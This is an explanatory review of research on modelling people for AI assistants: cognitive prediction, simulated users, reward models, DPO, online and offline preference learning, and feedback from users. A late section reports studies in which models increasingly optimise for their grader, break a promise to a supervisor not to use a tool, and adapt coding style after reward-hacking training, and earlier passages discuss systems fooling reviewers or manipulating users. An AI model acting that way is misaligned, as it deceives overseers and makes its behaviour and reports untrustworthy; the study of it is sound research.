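In the largest such test, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced a model called Centaur. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, with more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, records which one the participant played and what it paid, and continues to the next round. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They kept its original weights fixed and trained only added ones, equal to 0.15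 per cent of the total. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. The fine-tuned model's average −log p for these people's choices was 0.44, so it typically gave the choice the person made a probability of e^−0.44, or about 64 per cent. Cognitive models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments gave about 57 per cent. Llama without any fine-tuning gave 56 per cent, so after training on general text it could already predict people almost as well as the specialised models. Some of its accuracy came from adaptation, since the transcript included the participant's earlier choices. The comparison was also a little unfair to the cognitive models, because psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately.

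Centaur kept its lead when the researchers changed the experiments. It had trained on a game about spaceships and still did well when the story was about magic carpets. After training on a game with two options, it gave people's choices in a similar game with three options a typical probability of 66 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the cognitive model.

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person for a whole game. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why with a game in which one slot machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds reverse after 50 rounds. A player will stick with the better machine, then switch a few rounds after the reversal. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat their last choice will be right in almost every round, but if it plays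 the game itself, it will never switch machines.

Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the choices of a simulated learner in this game better than plain Llama did, but when it played alone it adapted less well, and in some runs it never switched. In another game, people explore more when they have more rounds left to use what they find. Centaur predicted their choices well but didn't reproduce this pattern in its own play. Binz and colleagues had run the same kind of check on that game and found that Centaur earned about as many points as people and explored about as much, so whether Centaur plays like people seems to depend on which features of play one measures.

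In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks that Centaur predicted best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always press J. Centaur's predictions got worse but were still better than those of the cognitive models in all four tasks. In two of the tasks, its predictions were still better even when it saw only the sequence of keys pressed. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat a choice.

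The result with the false order is less damaging than it sounds, because the transcripts showed a participant who kept pressing other keys, and a good predictor should have concluded that this person was ignoring the order. The result with bare key presses is more concerning. People's habit of repeating themselves helps to predict them in a familiar task, but it would be little use to a kitchen assistant that has to predict how a cook will react to something new.

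Some of the other criticism, including *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), is about whether Centaur is a theory of the human mind. An assistant doesn't need such a theory. As Namazova and colleagues point out, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well without modelling how they fold. But a simulated person has to generate every move itself, so its mistakes can build up, as they can in a system trained to drive by imitating people.

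### Simulating particular people

A family would want its assistant to predict its own members, not just people in general. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can predict one person when it has a lot of information about them. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants then filled in surveys, played economic games for money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which showed how consistent each person's answers were over time.

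In the latest version of the study, the researchers gave each person's information to Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, and asked it to answer as that person. They removed the answers to the test questions and any overlapping questions from that information. The table gives the share of the model's answers that matched the person's on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

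| Source of the prediction | Matching answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude, with demographic details only | 60.4% |
| Claude, with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude, with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model fine-tuned on other participants | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographic details were hardly better than giving everyone the most popular answer. Using the interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between these predictions and people's own consistency. A random fifth of the interview was enough for 67.1 per cent, so much less information would have achieved most of the improvement.

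The study also shows how pretraining on text reduces the need for task data. A conventional statistical model scored 72.6 per cent only after learning from other participants' answers to the same questions, while Claude did as well without seeing those answers.

The interview and surveys didn't improve predictions in the economic games, where money was at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. The simulated people played more like rational earners than the real people did. What people say about themselves therefore seems to predict their opinions better than it predicts how they will treat a stranger when generosity costs them money.

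In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results for opinions as well. They built "digital twins" of people by giving a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions. They then invited the same people to join 19 new studies, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared the people's answers with their twins' on 164 measures.

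The twins scored 0.748 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and the score falls in proportion to the distance between the twin's answer and the person's. A model given only demographic details scored 0.746, and one given no information about the person scored 0.734. Even random answers scored 0.629, so every method looks good on this scale. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers is more informative, because it measures whether a twin is above average when the person is. It averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic details alone, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent (0.20 squared) of the variation between people.

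The two studies disagree less than their main figures suggest. Park and colleagues used a newer model, added interviews, and predicted answers to an attitude survey partly from other answers to the same survey. Peng and colleagues asked questions that were less closely related to the information the twins were given. A kitchen assistant that predicts tomorrow's dinner from a long record of a cook's dinners has a task closer to Park and colleagues', but its task becomes closer to Peng and colleagues' when the cook has a baby or goes on a diet.

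Simulated people are too alike. When the simulations used only demographic details, the spread of their answers was 70 per cent of the real spread, and adding the interviews and surveys raised this to 87 per cent. An assistant trained on these simulations would learn from too few unusual people. Averages over many simulated people can also be unreliable, because the simulations exaggerated the effects of the five experiments, typically by a factor of 8.2 with demographic details and 4.9 with the full information.

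### Training an assistant with a simulated user

A user simulator is a program that plays the user, so that an assistant can practise without one. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used one to teach an assistant to look further ahead than its next reply. Ordinary RLHF usually scores one reply at a time, which favours an immediate answer over a question that would lead to a better answer later. Their method works like this:

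1. The designers give a language model a goal, such as a finished article, and instructions to act like a user who wants it. The assistant doesn't see the goal.
2. The simulated user makes a request, and the assistant drafts several possible replies.
3. For each reply, the program continues the conversation for a few turns, with the simulated user and the assistant each writing their own part.
4. It scores each finished conversation and averages the scores of those that began with the same reply.
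5. Training makes the assistant more likely to give replies with high averages.

The value of a reply m is therefore E[R(past, m, future)], the expected score R of the whole conversation, averaged over the futures that the simulator produces. The score is

R = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's rating.

Task success might be measured by how closely a document matches the target, and λ sets the penalty for making the user read and write a lot. The judge, another language model, rates how engaging the conversation was. Asking what tone an article should have can score higher than writing the whole article in the wrong tone.

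Wu and colleagues tested an assistant trained with a simulated user in a study of 201 people writing documents. Satisfaction was 17.6 per cent higher than with assistants trained in the usual way, and people spent 10.4 per cent less time. This shows that simulated practice can help real users, but how much the simulated user contributed is unclear because the assistant also had a different scoring rule.

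### How simulated users differ from people

The simulated user in CollabLLM was a chat assistant instructed to act like a user. Developers train chat assistants to be clear, patient and complete, but users are often none of these. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that better assistants made worse simulated users. They trained a model to write the user's side of conversations. When it simulated users in conversations about coding and maths, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent.

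*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with real people. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The same AI agent then did the same tasks with 31 simulated customers. It succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

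The simulated customers made the job easier. They tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, where a person might ask only for help with a return. They also complained less when things went wrong. Short messages made up 29 per cent of people's turns and 1 per cent of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15 per cent of their turns, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-4o. On a scale of overall similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

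More surprisingly, models trained to imitate users did worse on this scale than many ordinary assistants. Naous and colleagues' model scored 62.0 and sometimes opened a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues think these small models couldn't follow the detailed instructions for each task. A model that sounds like a user can therefore still be a poor substitute for a user with a specific goal.

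Later models have narrowed the gap. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports a small user model that produces 100 usable conversations for 11 cents, compared with $205.20 for GPT-5.6-Sol, though real conversations were still 28.2 per cent ahead of it on naturalness. In *PersonaForge* (2026), people who read 64 conversations told real users from simulated ones only 51.6 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. But only 16 of the conversations were real, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. A simulator can also produce convincing individual conversations while leaving out whole groups of users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) checked 24 simulators for this problem and found behaviours that they missed and others that they invented.

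### Whether the practice carries over

An unrealistic simulator might still be good enough to train with. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulated user. One copy trained with a language model instructed to act like a user, and another with the same model after fine-tuning on users' messages from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations. Two other language models scored the conversations.

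Next, 283 people did writing tasks with two of the assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained original 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned user 58 per cent of the time.

The failed training looked successful when the first assistant was tested with the role-playing user it had trained with, because its score rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. It scored only 72.9 with the fine-tuned user. The other assistant scored 82.5 with the fine-tuned user and 88.7 with the role-playing user, although it had not trained with the role-playing one. As with the cloned drivers, the gap grew as the conversations went on.

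On a benchmark built from real users' requests, assistants did better after training with a larger simulated user if that user was a fine-tuned language model, but not significantly better if it was a model simply told to play the role. Telling the role-playing model to be impatient, or to vary its behaviour in other ways, helped somewhat, though less than fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's advantage was largest in creative writing and absent in maths and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in maths and coding depends mostly on finding the correct answer, so it matters less who is asking.

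This finding limits how far pretraining on text relaxes the data condition. The role-playing model had learned from a huge amount of human writing but still needed examples of people talking to assistants. The finding also seems to conflict with CollabLLM, which used a role-playing user and did help people. CollabLLM's look-ahead scoring may explain its success, since it rewards short conversations and useful questions, which probably help most users even if the simulated one is unrealistic. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also reports that practice with imperfect simulated users carried over to people. Those people answered fewer of the trained assistant's questions, an effect the simulation had not been designed to reproduce. They may have stopped once they felt they had said enough.

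### The objection to modelling people at all

All this work assumes that better human models are desirable. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argued for caution about building human models into very capable AI systems, and for more research on systems that don't use them.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main concern was that giving an AI system a model of people makes its work harder to check. In their example, a system designs a city's transit network, and people review the plan before building it. A plan that looks good to the reviewers probably is good if the system has no model of people, but a system with such a model may have found a plan that suits the reviewers' judgement instead of the city. They compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject.

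Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 per cent of the plans a system might propose are good, and that reviewers approve 90 per cent of good plans and 10 per cent of bad ones. An approved plan then has a 69 per cent chance of being good (0.18/(0.18 + 0.08)). If the system has learned what reviewers overlook, so that they approve 60 per cent of its bad plans, the chance falls to 27 per cent (0.18/(0.18 + 0.48)), although the reviewers are as careful as before.

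*Thoughts on Human Models* gives several other reasons for caution about modeling people. A system that can predict people accurately needs only a small change to manipulate them. Coding mistakes could also do more harm. If a system represents what people value, a mistake as simple as a reversed sign could make it pursue the opposite. Someone could also threaten the things people value in order to pressure the system. Finally, a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

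Kumar and Garrabrant didn't consider these arguments decisive. They acknowledged that it is hard to give a system useful work without some model of what people want, and that even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. Human oversight adds another difficulty, since every correction gives the system information about the person who made it.

The choice they described, whether to avoid human models, is largely no longer available for general-purpose systems. They expected that training on human text would be more likely to produce human models than training in computer-generated worlds, and developers have trained their most capable systems on human text. A designer can still avoid human models in a narrow system, such as one that arranges components on a chip. But leaving a model of the cook out of a kitchen assistant will achieve little if the assistant runs on a language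 model that already contains one.

How much of the objection remains depends on what the system does with its model. Predicting what people do, predicting what they approve of, and acting on those predictions are separate abilities. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model that played someone searching for information predicted judgements well, ranking search systems much as human assessors did, but it predicted conduct badly, writing messages that averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. Zhou and colleagues found that models predicted both poorly in customer service. For example, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than the people who had dealt with it did, by more than half the length of the scale.

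An assistant can use either kind of prediction to help people or to manipulate them. Suppose it predicts that the cook will enjoy a bland soup more if the menu calls it "grandmother's recipe". It could use this prediction to avoid misleading the cook, or to get a better rating for a bad soup. Which it does depends largely on what its training rewarded. *MIMESIS* (2026), which trains agents with simulated users, includes persuasion among its tasks and warns that a higher reward for persuasion doesn't mean the user is better off.

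The argument about manipulation is therefore now mainly a reason to be careful about what systems are trained to pursue and how much they learn about particular people. The personal details that helped Claude predict someone's opinions would presumably also help a system change those opinions.

The argument about checking has weakened the least. If one language model plays the user, another scores the conversation and a third reviews the result, all three were trained on much the same text and may share the same blind spots. Zhou and colleagues recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to test it, which removes part of the problem. Asking people which reply they prefer removes more, but still measures what looks good to them. For a transit plan, the city could also test the proposed timetable against records of real journeys to measure how long people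 would wait, which reviewers' preferences don't measure.

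## Reward signals from stored human judgements

When no instrument can supply a score, as with the clarity of a recipe, developers fit a reward model to people's judgements. They often collect the judgements once and then train a system on them for a long time. The choice between learning about people in advance and learning about them in use depends on how much a system can learn from a fixed set of judgements and what it gains if people continue to judge its work.

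### From comparisons to scores

Raters usually compare two answers to the same request, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between the answers' scores into the probability of each choice:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Suppose someone asks the kitchen assistant what to cook with leeks and eggs, and the reward model gives a frittata 1.5 points and a soufflé 0.5. The gap is 1 point, so the model predicts that a rater will choose the frittata with probability σ(1), or 73 per cent. Training compares this prediction with the rater's actual choice, using the loss

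L = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the rater chose the frittata and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the rater chose the soufflé. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to each score equals the probability the model gave to the rejected answer, which is 0.27 if the rater chose the frittata and 0.73 if the rater chose the soufflé, so judgements that the model gave a low probability change the scores more.

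Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a request changes no prediction. Zhou and Biyik (2026) also note in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* that each comparison provides at most one bit of information.

The formula also assumes that all raters share one scale. Suppose three members of a family rank curry, pasta and soup in the orders curry–pasta–soup, pasta–soup–curry and soup–curry–pasta. Two of the three then prefer curry to pasta, two prefer pasta to soup, and two prefer soup to curry. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, a problem that Swamy and colleagues raise in their work on fine-tuning. The best fit gives all three dishes the same score.

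Once developers have a reward model, they train the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a request, y is the policy's answer, π is the policy and π₀ is the model it started from. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model, and β sets the penalty for drifting. The best policy under this rule multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model suggests the frittata 20 per cent of the time and the soufflé 80 per cent, a β of 1 raises the frittata to 40 per cent. A β of 0.25 raises it to 93 per cent.

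### Skipping the reward model

Developers can also train the policy on the stored pairs directly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, set out the derivation. Solving the rule for the best policy for r gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the request.

This last term cancels when we subtract one answer's score from another's. The policy's own probabilities can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley–Terry loss:

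L = −log σ(β log(π(winner)/π₀(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π₀(loser))).

This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model, and the policy doesn't generate text during training. A variant, IPO, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, which pushes the gap between the preferred and rejected responses towards a fixed target. Both methods are simpler than reinforcement learning and need less compute. In theory they should also lead to the same policy, but in practice they have usually done worse.

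### Stored answers against fresh ones

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated why. Their models were small by today's standards, but the comparison was unusually well controlled. They used four public collections of human judgements: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, Anthropic's comparisons of answers for helpfulness and for harmlessness, and votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots side by side. The experiment worked like this:

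1. The researchers trained a preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human judgements. They called it "golden", treated its verdicts as the truth, and relabelled all the stored pairs with it.
2. In one arm, they trained a policy with 770 million parameters on the relabelled pairs, using the IPO loss.
3. In the other arm, they fitted a smaller preference model to the same relabelled pairs and froze it. The policy wrote two fresh answers to each request, the frozen model picked a winner, and the policy trained on the result with the same IPO loss.
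4. The golden model then compared each policy's answers to 2,048 requests with those of a fixed opponent.

A policy that drifts further from its starting model has had more opportunity to improve, so the researchers compared policies that had drifted the same amount, as measured by the KL divergence.

Fresh sampling generally gave better answers than training on stored pairs for the same drift from the starting model. Its best policies also beat the best ones trained on stored pairs in all four datasets, by more on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. The researchers had tried several training settings for the stored pairs and only one for the fresh samples, so more careful tuning doesn't explain fresh sampling's advantage. However, they did not equalise computing power, and fresh sampling uses more.

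Both arms used the same human data, since the frozen model only predicted judgements of the fresh answers from the stored pairs. Fresh sampling performed better because it made better use of those judgements, so the result is not evidence in favour of learning about people during use.

The researchers tested five explanations:

- **Fresh samples cover more kinds of answer.** They saved every pair from the fresh-sampling arm, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them as stored data. This helped little, except on Chatbot Arena, where it closed most of the gap. A little shuffling did no harm, but more made the results much worse, so it seems to matter that the policy sees answers like its own current ones.
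- **The stored answers are too poor.** They replaced both answers in each pair with ones from a fully trained policy. The new policy ended up only slightly better than the starting model.
- **Policies trained on stored pairs are worse judges.** The preference models did judge more accurately than the policies. But among policies trained on stored pairs, better judges did not write better answers. The policies trained on fresh samples wrote best, although they picked the winner in stored pairs less than half the time.
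- **The loss is at fault because it contrasts a winner with a loser.** The researchers tried simply training on the winners. The gap remained on most of the collections they tested, although shuffled fresh data now did about as well as fresh sampling.
- **Larger policies would close the gap.** Policies with up to 11 billion parameters narrowed it, but only slowly.

Including at least one answer from the starting model in each pair did help. Policies seem to learn most from comparisons between answers they might produce.

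Part of the reason may be that training on stored pairs made the winning answers less likely as well as the losing ones. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it can fall even when both probabilities drop, as long as the loser's drops further. The lost probability goes to other answers, including some unlike any a rater has seen. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the loss restrains drift properly only while the policy is close to its starting model. They weighted each stored pair based on how likely the current policy was to write those two answers, and capped the weights. This reduced the later decline in quality without any new sampling.

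### Why fresh samples help

Swamy and colleagues use a maze to illustrate their explanation that judging is often easier than producing. Someone judging a route only has to check that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while someone walking the maze has to know the right direction at every junction.

They tested this on summaries. They took a policy already trained by DPO, drew 25 summaries of each text from it, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same stored pairs, and trained the policy further on the best and worst. The policy improved without any new human data. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as larger ones, which supports the idea that judging summaries is easier than writing them.

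If the explanation is right, the advantage of fresh sampling should also disappear when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers created two such cases. In one, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and fresh sampling improved its win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. In the other, they scored summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. A judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it out. Fresh sampling gave no improvement there. These are good tests because either could have contradicted the explanation, but they involve only one kind of task, and a language model judged the main comparisons.

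Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, look for the cause in human psychology. According to prospect theory, which describes how people make risky choices, people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of typical ones. For example, someone with a 60 per cent chance of winning $50 and a 20 per cent chance of winning $100 might act as if the chances were 50 and 30 per cent. Liu and colleagues argue that people have a similarly distorted impression of what a language model can produce, and that samples from the current model match this impression more closely than answers from a much better or worse model.

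The researchers therefore changed the training objective to imitate the distortion. The new version updates the reference model after each step and limits how much any one word's probability can count. In tests of following instructions, policies trained on fresh samples had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of policies trained on stored data. With the new objective, stored data did as well as fresh samples, provided the researchers chose it well.

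This result shows that fresh sampling is not always necessary. It is weaker evidence for the psychological explanation, because Liu and colleagues assumed that people misjudge text the way they misjudge gambles. Their changes also worked in mathematics, where they could draw new samples up to 64 times less often without losing performance. The correctness of a proof does not depend on how people perceive it, so the benefit may come from steadier training instead.

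### Over-optimisation of a frozen judge

In both arms of the 2024 experiment, the policies improved at first and then got worse as they drifted further, a pattern called over-optimisation. The frozen preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the stored answers, and the policy kept training on the model's errors. Larger policies reached a higher peak, but at about the same amount of drift, and then also declined.

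Under the rule for the best policy, a rare error in the reward model can come to dominate the assistant's suggestions. Suppose that, before training, one in a thousand suggestions is a needlessly elaborate dish, which the reward model scores 5 points too high, and that all suggestions would otherwise score the same. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the elaborate dish by exp(5), or about 148, and the assistant suggests it 13 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, it suggests the dish 96 per cent of the time. The error hardly affects the reward model's accuracy on the stored pairs, so developers who check only those pairs would probably miss it.

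A stronger penalty for drift keeps the mistake rare, but it also limits how much the policy can learn from correct scores. To fix the mistake itself, the developers need a judgement from someone who has tasted the dish.

### New judgements on current answers

If people rate the assistant's current suggestions, they will see the elaborate dish 13 per cent of the time instead of once in a thousand, and a few bad ratings will lower its score. The developers can then refit the reward model, train the policy again and collect another round of ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats this repetition as part of RLHF, with the human refining the objective as the system's behaviour changes. Developers who fit a reward model once and then freeze it leave out this part of RLHF.

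New judgements correct overly high scores more easily than overly low ones. If the reward model underrates a dish, the assistant suggests it less often, so raters have fewer chances to correct the score. The robot car in the merging study had this problem because it never tried to pull in ahead of the driver.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows when the problem need not be serious. A greedy method always trains towards its current best estimate of the reward, without deliberately exploring. The penalty for drift still produces some exploration, because any answer the starting model might give remains possible. If all scores lie between −5 and 5 and β is 1, an answer can become at most exp(10) (about 22,000) times rarer. This limit is enough for a proof that covers unlimited rounds, but in practice raters might never see such a rare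 answer again.

Under Kang's assumptions, a method that collects new judgements each round loses only a finite total reward by ranking the wrong answer first, however long it runs. A method that learns from stored comparisons needs only a fixed number of extra comparisons to cut its expected loss to a tenth, whereas under earlier guarantees it needed about ten times as many comparisons in total. Those guarantees were about recovering the exact probability of every answer, while Kang considers only whether the reward model ranks the best answer first.

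The assumptions are strong. One of the reward functions under consideration must be correct, and the best answer to every request must beat all the others by at least a fixed margin. Someone who likes frittata and soufflé equally would break the second condition. The paper supports its proofs with a simulation but reports no trials with people. It also doesn't explain the gap that Tang and colleagues found, because its repeated rounds add new human judgements and theirs did not.

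### Choosing what to ask

Human judgements cost time and money, so it makes sense to ask the most informative questions. The method that Zhou and Biyik use chooses the question Q with the highest value of

H(answer | Q) − E[H(answer | Q, θ)].

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, θ is one possible reward model, and E averages over the models that are still plausible. A question is useful when the plausible models confidently disagree about the answer. Suppose the assistant has two equally likely models of a cook's preferences. If both predict that the cook is equally likely to choose rice or potatoes, the answer is uncertain but won't help distinguish the models, so the question is expected to provide 1 − 1 = 0 bits of information. If one model gives a 95 per cent chance of choosing curry over stew and the other gives 5 per cent, the question is expected to provide 1 − 0.29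 = 0.71 bits.

This formula requires many plausible reward models, which take a lot of computation to train separately. Zhou and Biyik instead let the network vary in only 200 directions and tracked their uncertainty about those directions. They updated this belief after each answer without retraining on earlier answers. They tested the method on 12 tasks, including simulated walking, twirling a pen with a robotic hand and finding a way through a maze, with 60 questions per task. It predicted preferences at least as well as four other methods and took about a fifth of the time needed to train a group of separate networks.

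A family might answer sixty questions in an evening. But a program generated most of the answers from a known reward function, and the method assumes that one person gave them all. None of the five methods did well at predicting answers from a crowd of real people. Zhou and Biyik also don't know whether their method would work for reward models as large as those used with language models. Of the three rules they tried for selecting questions, only this one did at least as well as choosing at random with all five methods.

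Stored judgements can also provide the starting point for new learning. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) proposes an algorithm that uses stored preferences to form an initial probability distribution over reward functions, then updates it while acting. The algorithm accounts for differences in competence between raters, so it can give less weight to careless ones. At each step, it samples a reward function from the distribution, takes the action that looks best under that function, and learns from the result. It therefore still tries unlikely possibilities occasionally. In a simple setting where the reward is a weighted sum of features, the stored preferences considerably reduced the reward lost while learning.

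This is a pretrained human model used as a prior. In the same way, recordings of other cooks could shorten the assistant's list of theories about a new cook. After release, users' ratings and clicks can provide more evidence, and developers can also fit reward models to individuals.

### Models that follow the grader

A policy can exploit a reward model's mistakes without representing the reward model. A capable language model may also learn that it is being graded and try to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that aims to satisfy its grader and one that aims to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

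To separate the grader's preferences from the users', the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, so that the copies learned opposite beliefs. If both copies write in the style they learned the grader prefers, the model is optimising for the grader rather than for users. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have recognised a test and done what it thought the testers wanted.

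The researchers used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, to set the grader's preferences against those of users or OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, against invented European laws. They first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified that party, but had trouble with the model trained to please users.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later versions being better at absorbing the documents, and found that none accounted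 for the trend.

In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task; OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty; OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

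The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the 9 per cent is the striking figure. The model became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted the opposite. If so, honest behaviour in a test may show only that the model expects a grader to check for honesty.

Training that rewards cheating can strengthen a model's tendency to adapt its work to a grader's supposed preference. Researchers compared an open model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. Changing the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's coding style by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

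These experiments used an automatic code checker as the grader, so they don't show how strongly a reward model fitted to human judgements would produce the same effect. But Højmark and colleagues count such reward models as graders too, and their argument about detection applies to both. New human judgements can correct a reward model that overrates elaborate dishes, but as long as the raters reward what the family wants, those judgements can't distinguish an assistant that cares what the family wants from one that has learned what its raters reward.

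## Reward signals from users after release

Users show what they think of an assistant's work as they use it. They press a thumbs-up button, delete code it wrote, rephrase a request, or stop using it. Developers can turn this behaviour into a reward signal and train the model on it. The data is much cheaper than paid ratings, and it covers the model's current answers, which a reward model fitted to old answers may score inaccurately. But each signal measures something slightly different from whether the assistant helped.

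### What a released system can observe

| Signal | What it measures | How it can mislead | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the user felt strongly enough to press a button | Many people never press it, and those who do may like flattery | Within seconds |
| Accepted suggestion | Whether the suggestion looked useful | People accept things without checking them | Within seconds |
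| Edit that the user keeps | Whether the work survived some use | People also keep bad work that they never look at again | Minutes to weeks |
| Rephrased request or correction | Whether the answer missed the point, and often how | The user may have changed their mind | With the next message |
| Returning users | Whether people come back | Habit and dependence also bring people back | Days to months |
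| Measured outcome, such as a passed test or lower blood pressure | A result in the world | It may have other causes, or be only part of what the person wanted | Seconds for a software test, years for some health outcomes |

The fastest signals are often the easiest to increase without helping users. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes an example from Copilot, the company's tool for suggesting code. GitHub first optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for the number of characters that programmers accept and keep, which rose by 20 per cent with its new model.

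Follow-up messages are more informative because users often explain what was wrong. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat. About 27 per cent refined an earlier request or gave feedback on the answer, and another 5 per cent repeated a request without adding anything. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. Most satisfied users seem to leave without comment, but so do users who give up, which makes the end of a conversation hard to interpret.

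### The case for learning from use

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue broadly for this kind of learning. They want AI systems to keep learning throughout their lifetimes, from rewards grounded in what happens in their environment instead of people's advance judgements. For example, an expert might read a recipe and guess how good the dish would be, while a grounded reward would depend on what happened when someone cooked and ate it. A system that learned this way could discover a good dish that every expert would have rejected.

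Silver and Sutton still give people a role by proposing a high-level objective that represents human goals and a lower-level reward function that selects and combines measurements to serve it. A small amount of human guidance could then direct a large amount of independent learning. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, objects that they don't explain how the system would choose its measurements or what it would do when two of them conflict. If a family asks for help eating better, the assistant might measure vegetables bought, body weight and empty plates, and these will often conflict. If the assistant chooses between them based on users' approval, it still depends on how well that approval reflects what is good for the family.

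Jin and colleagues, who mostly work at Meta, tested how much a model could learn from ordinary conversations. They used two methods:

- If a user's next message contained feedback, the model rewrote its earlier answer to take account of it. Training then taught the model to prefer the rewritten answer to the original.
- If there was no feedback, the model wrote 64 answers to the request. A reward model scored them using a summary of the user's past conversations, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

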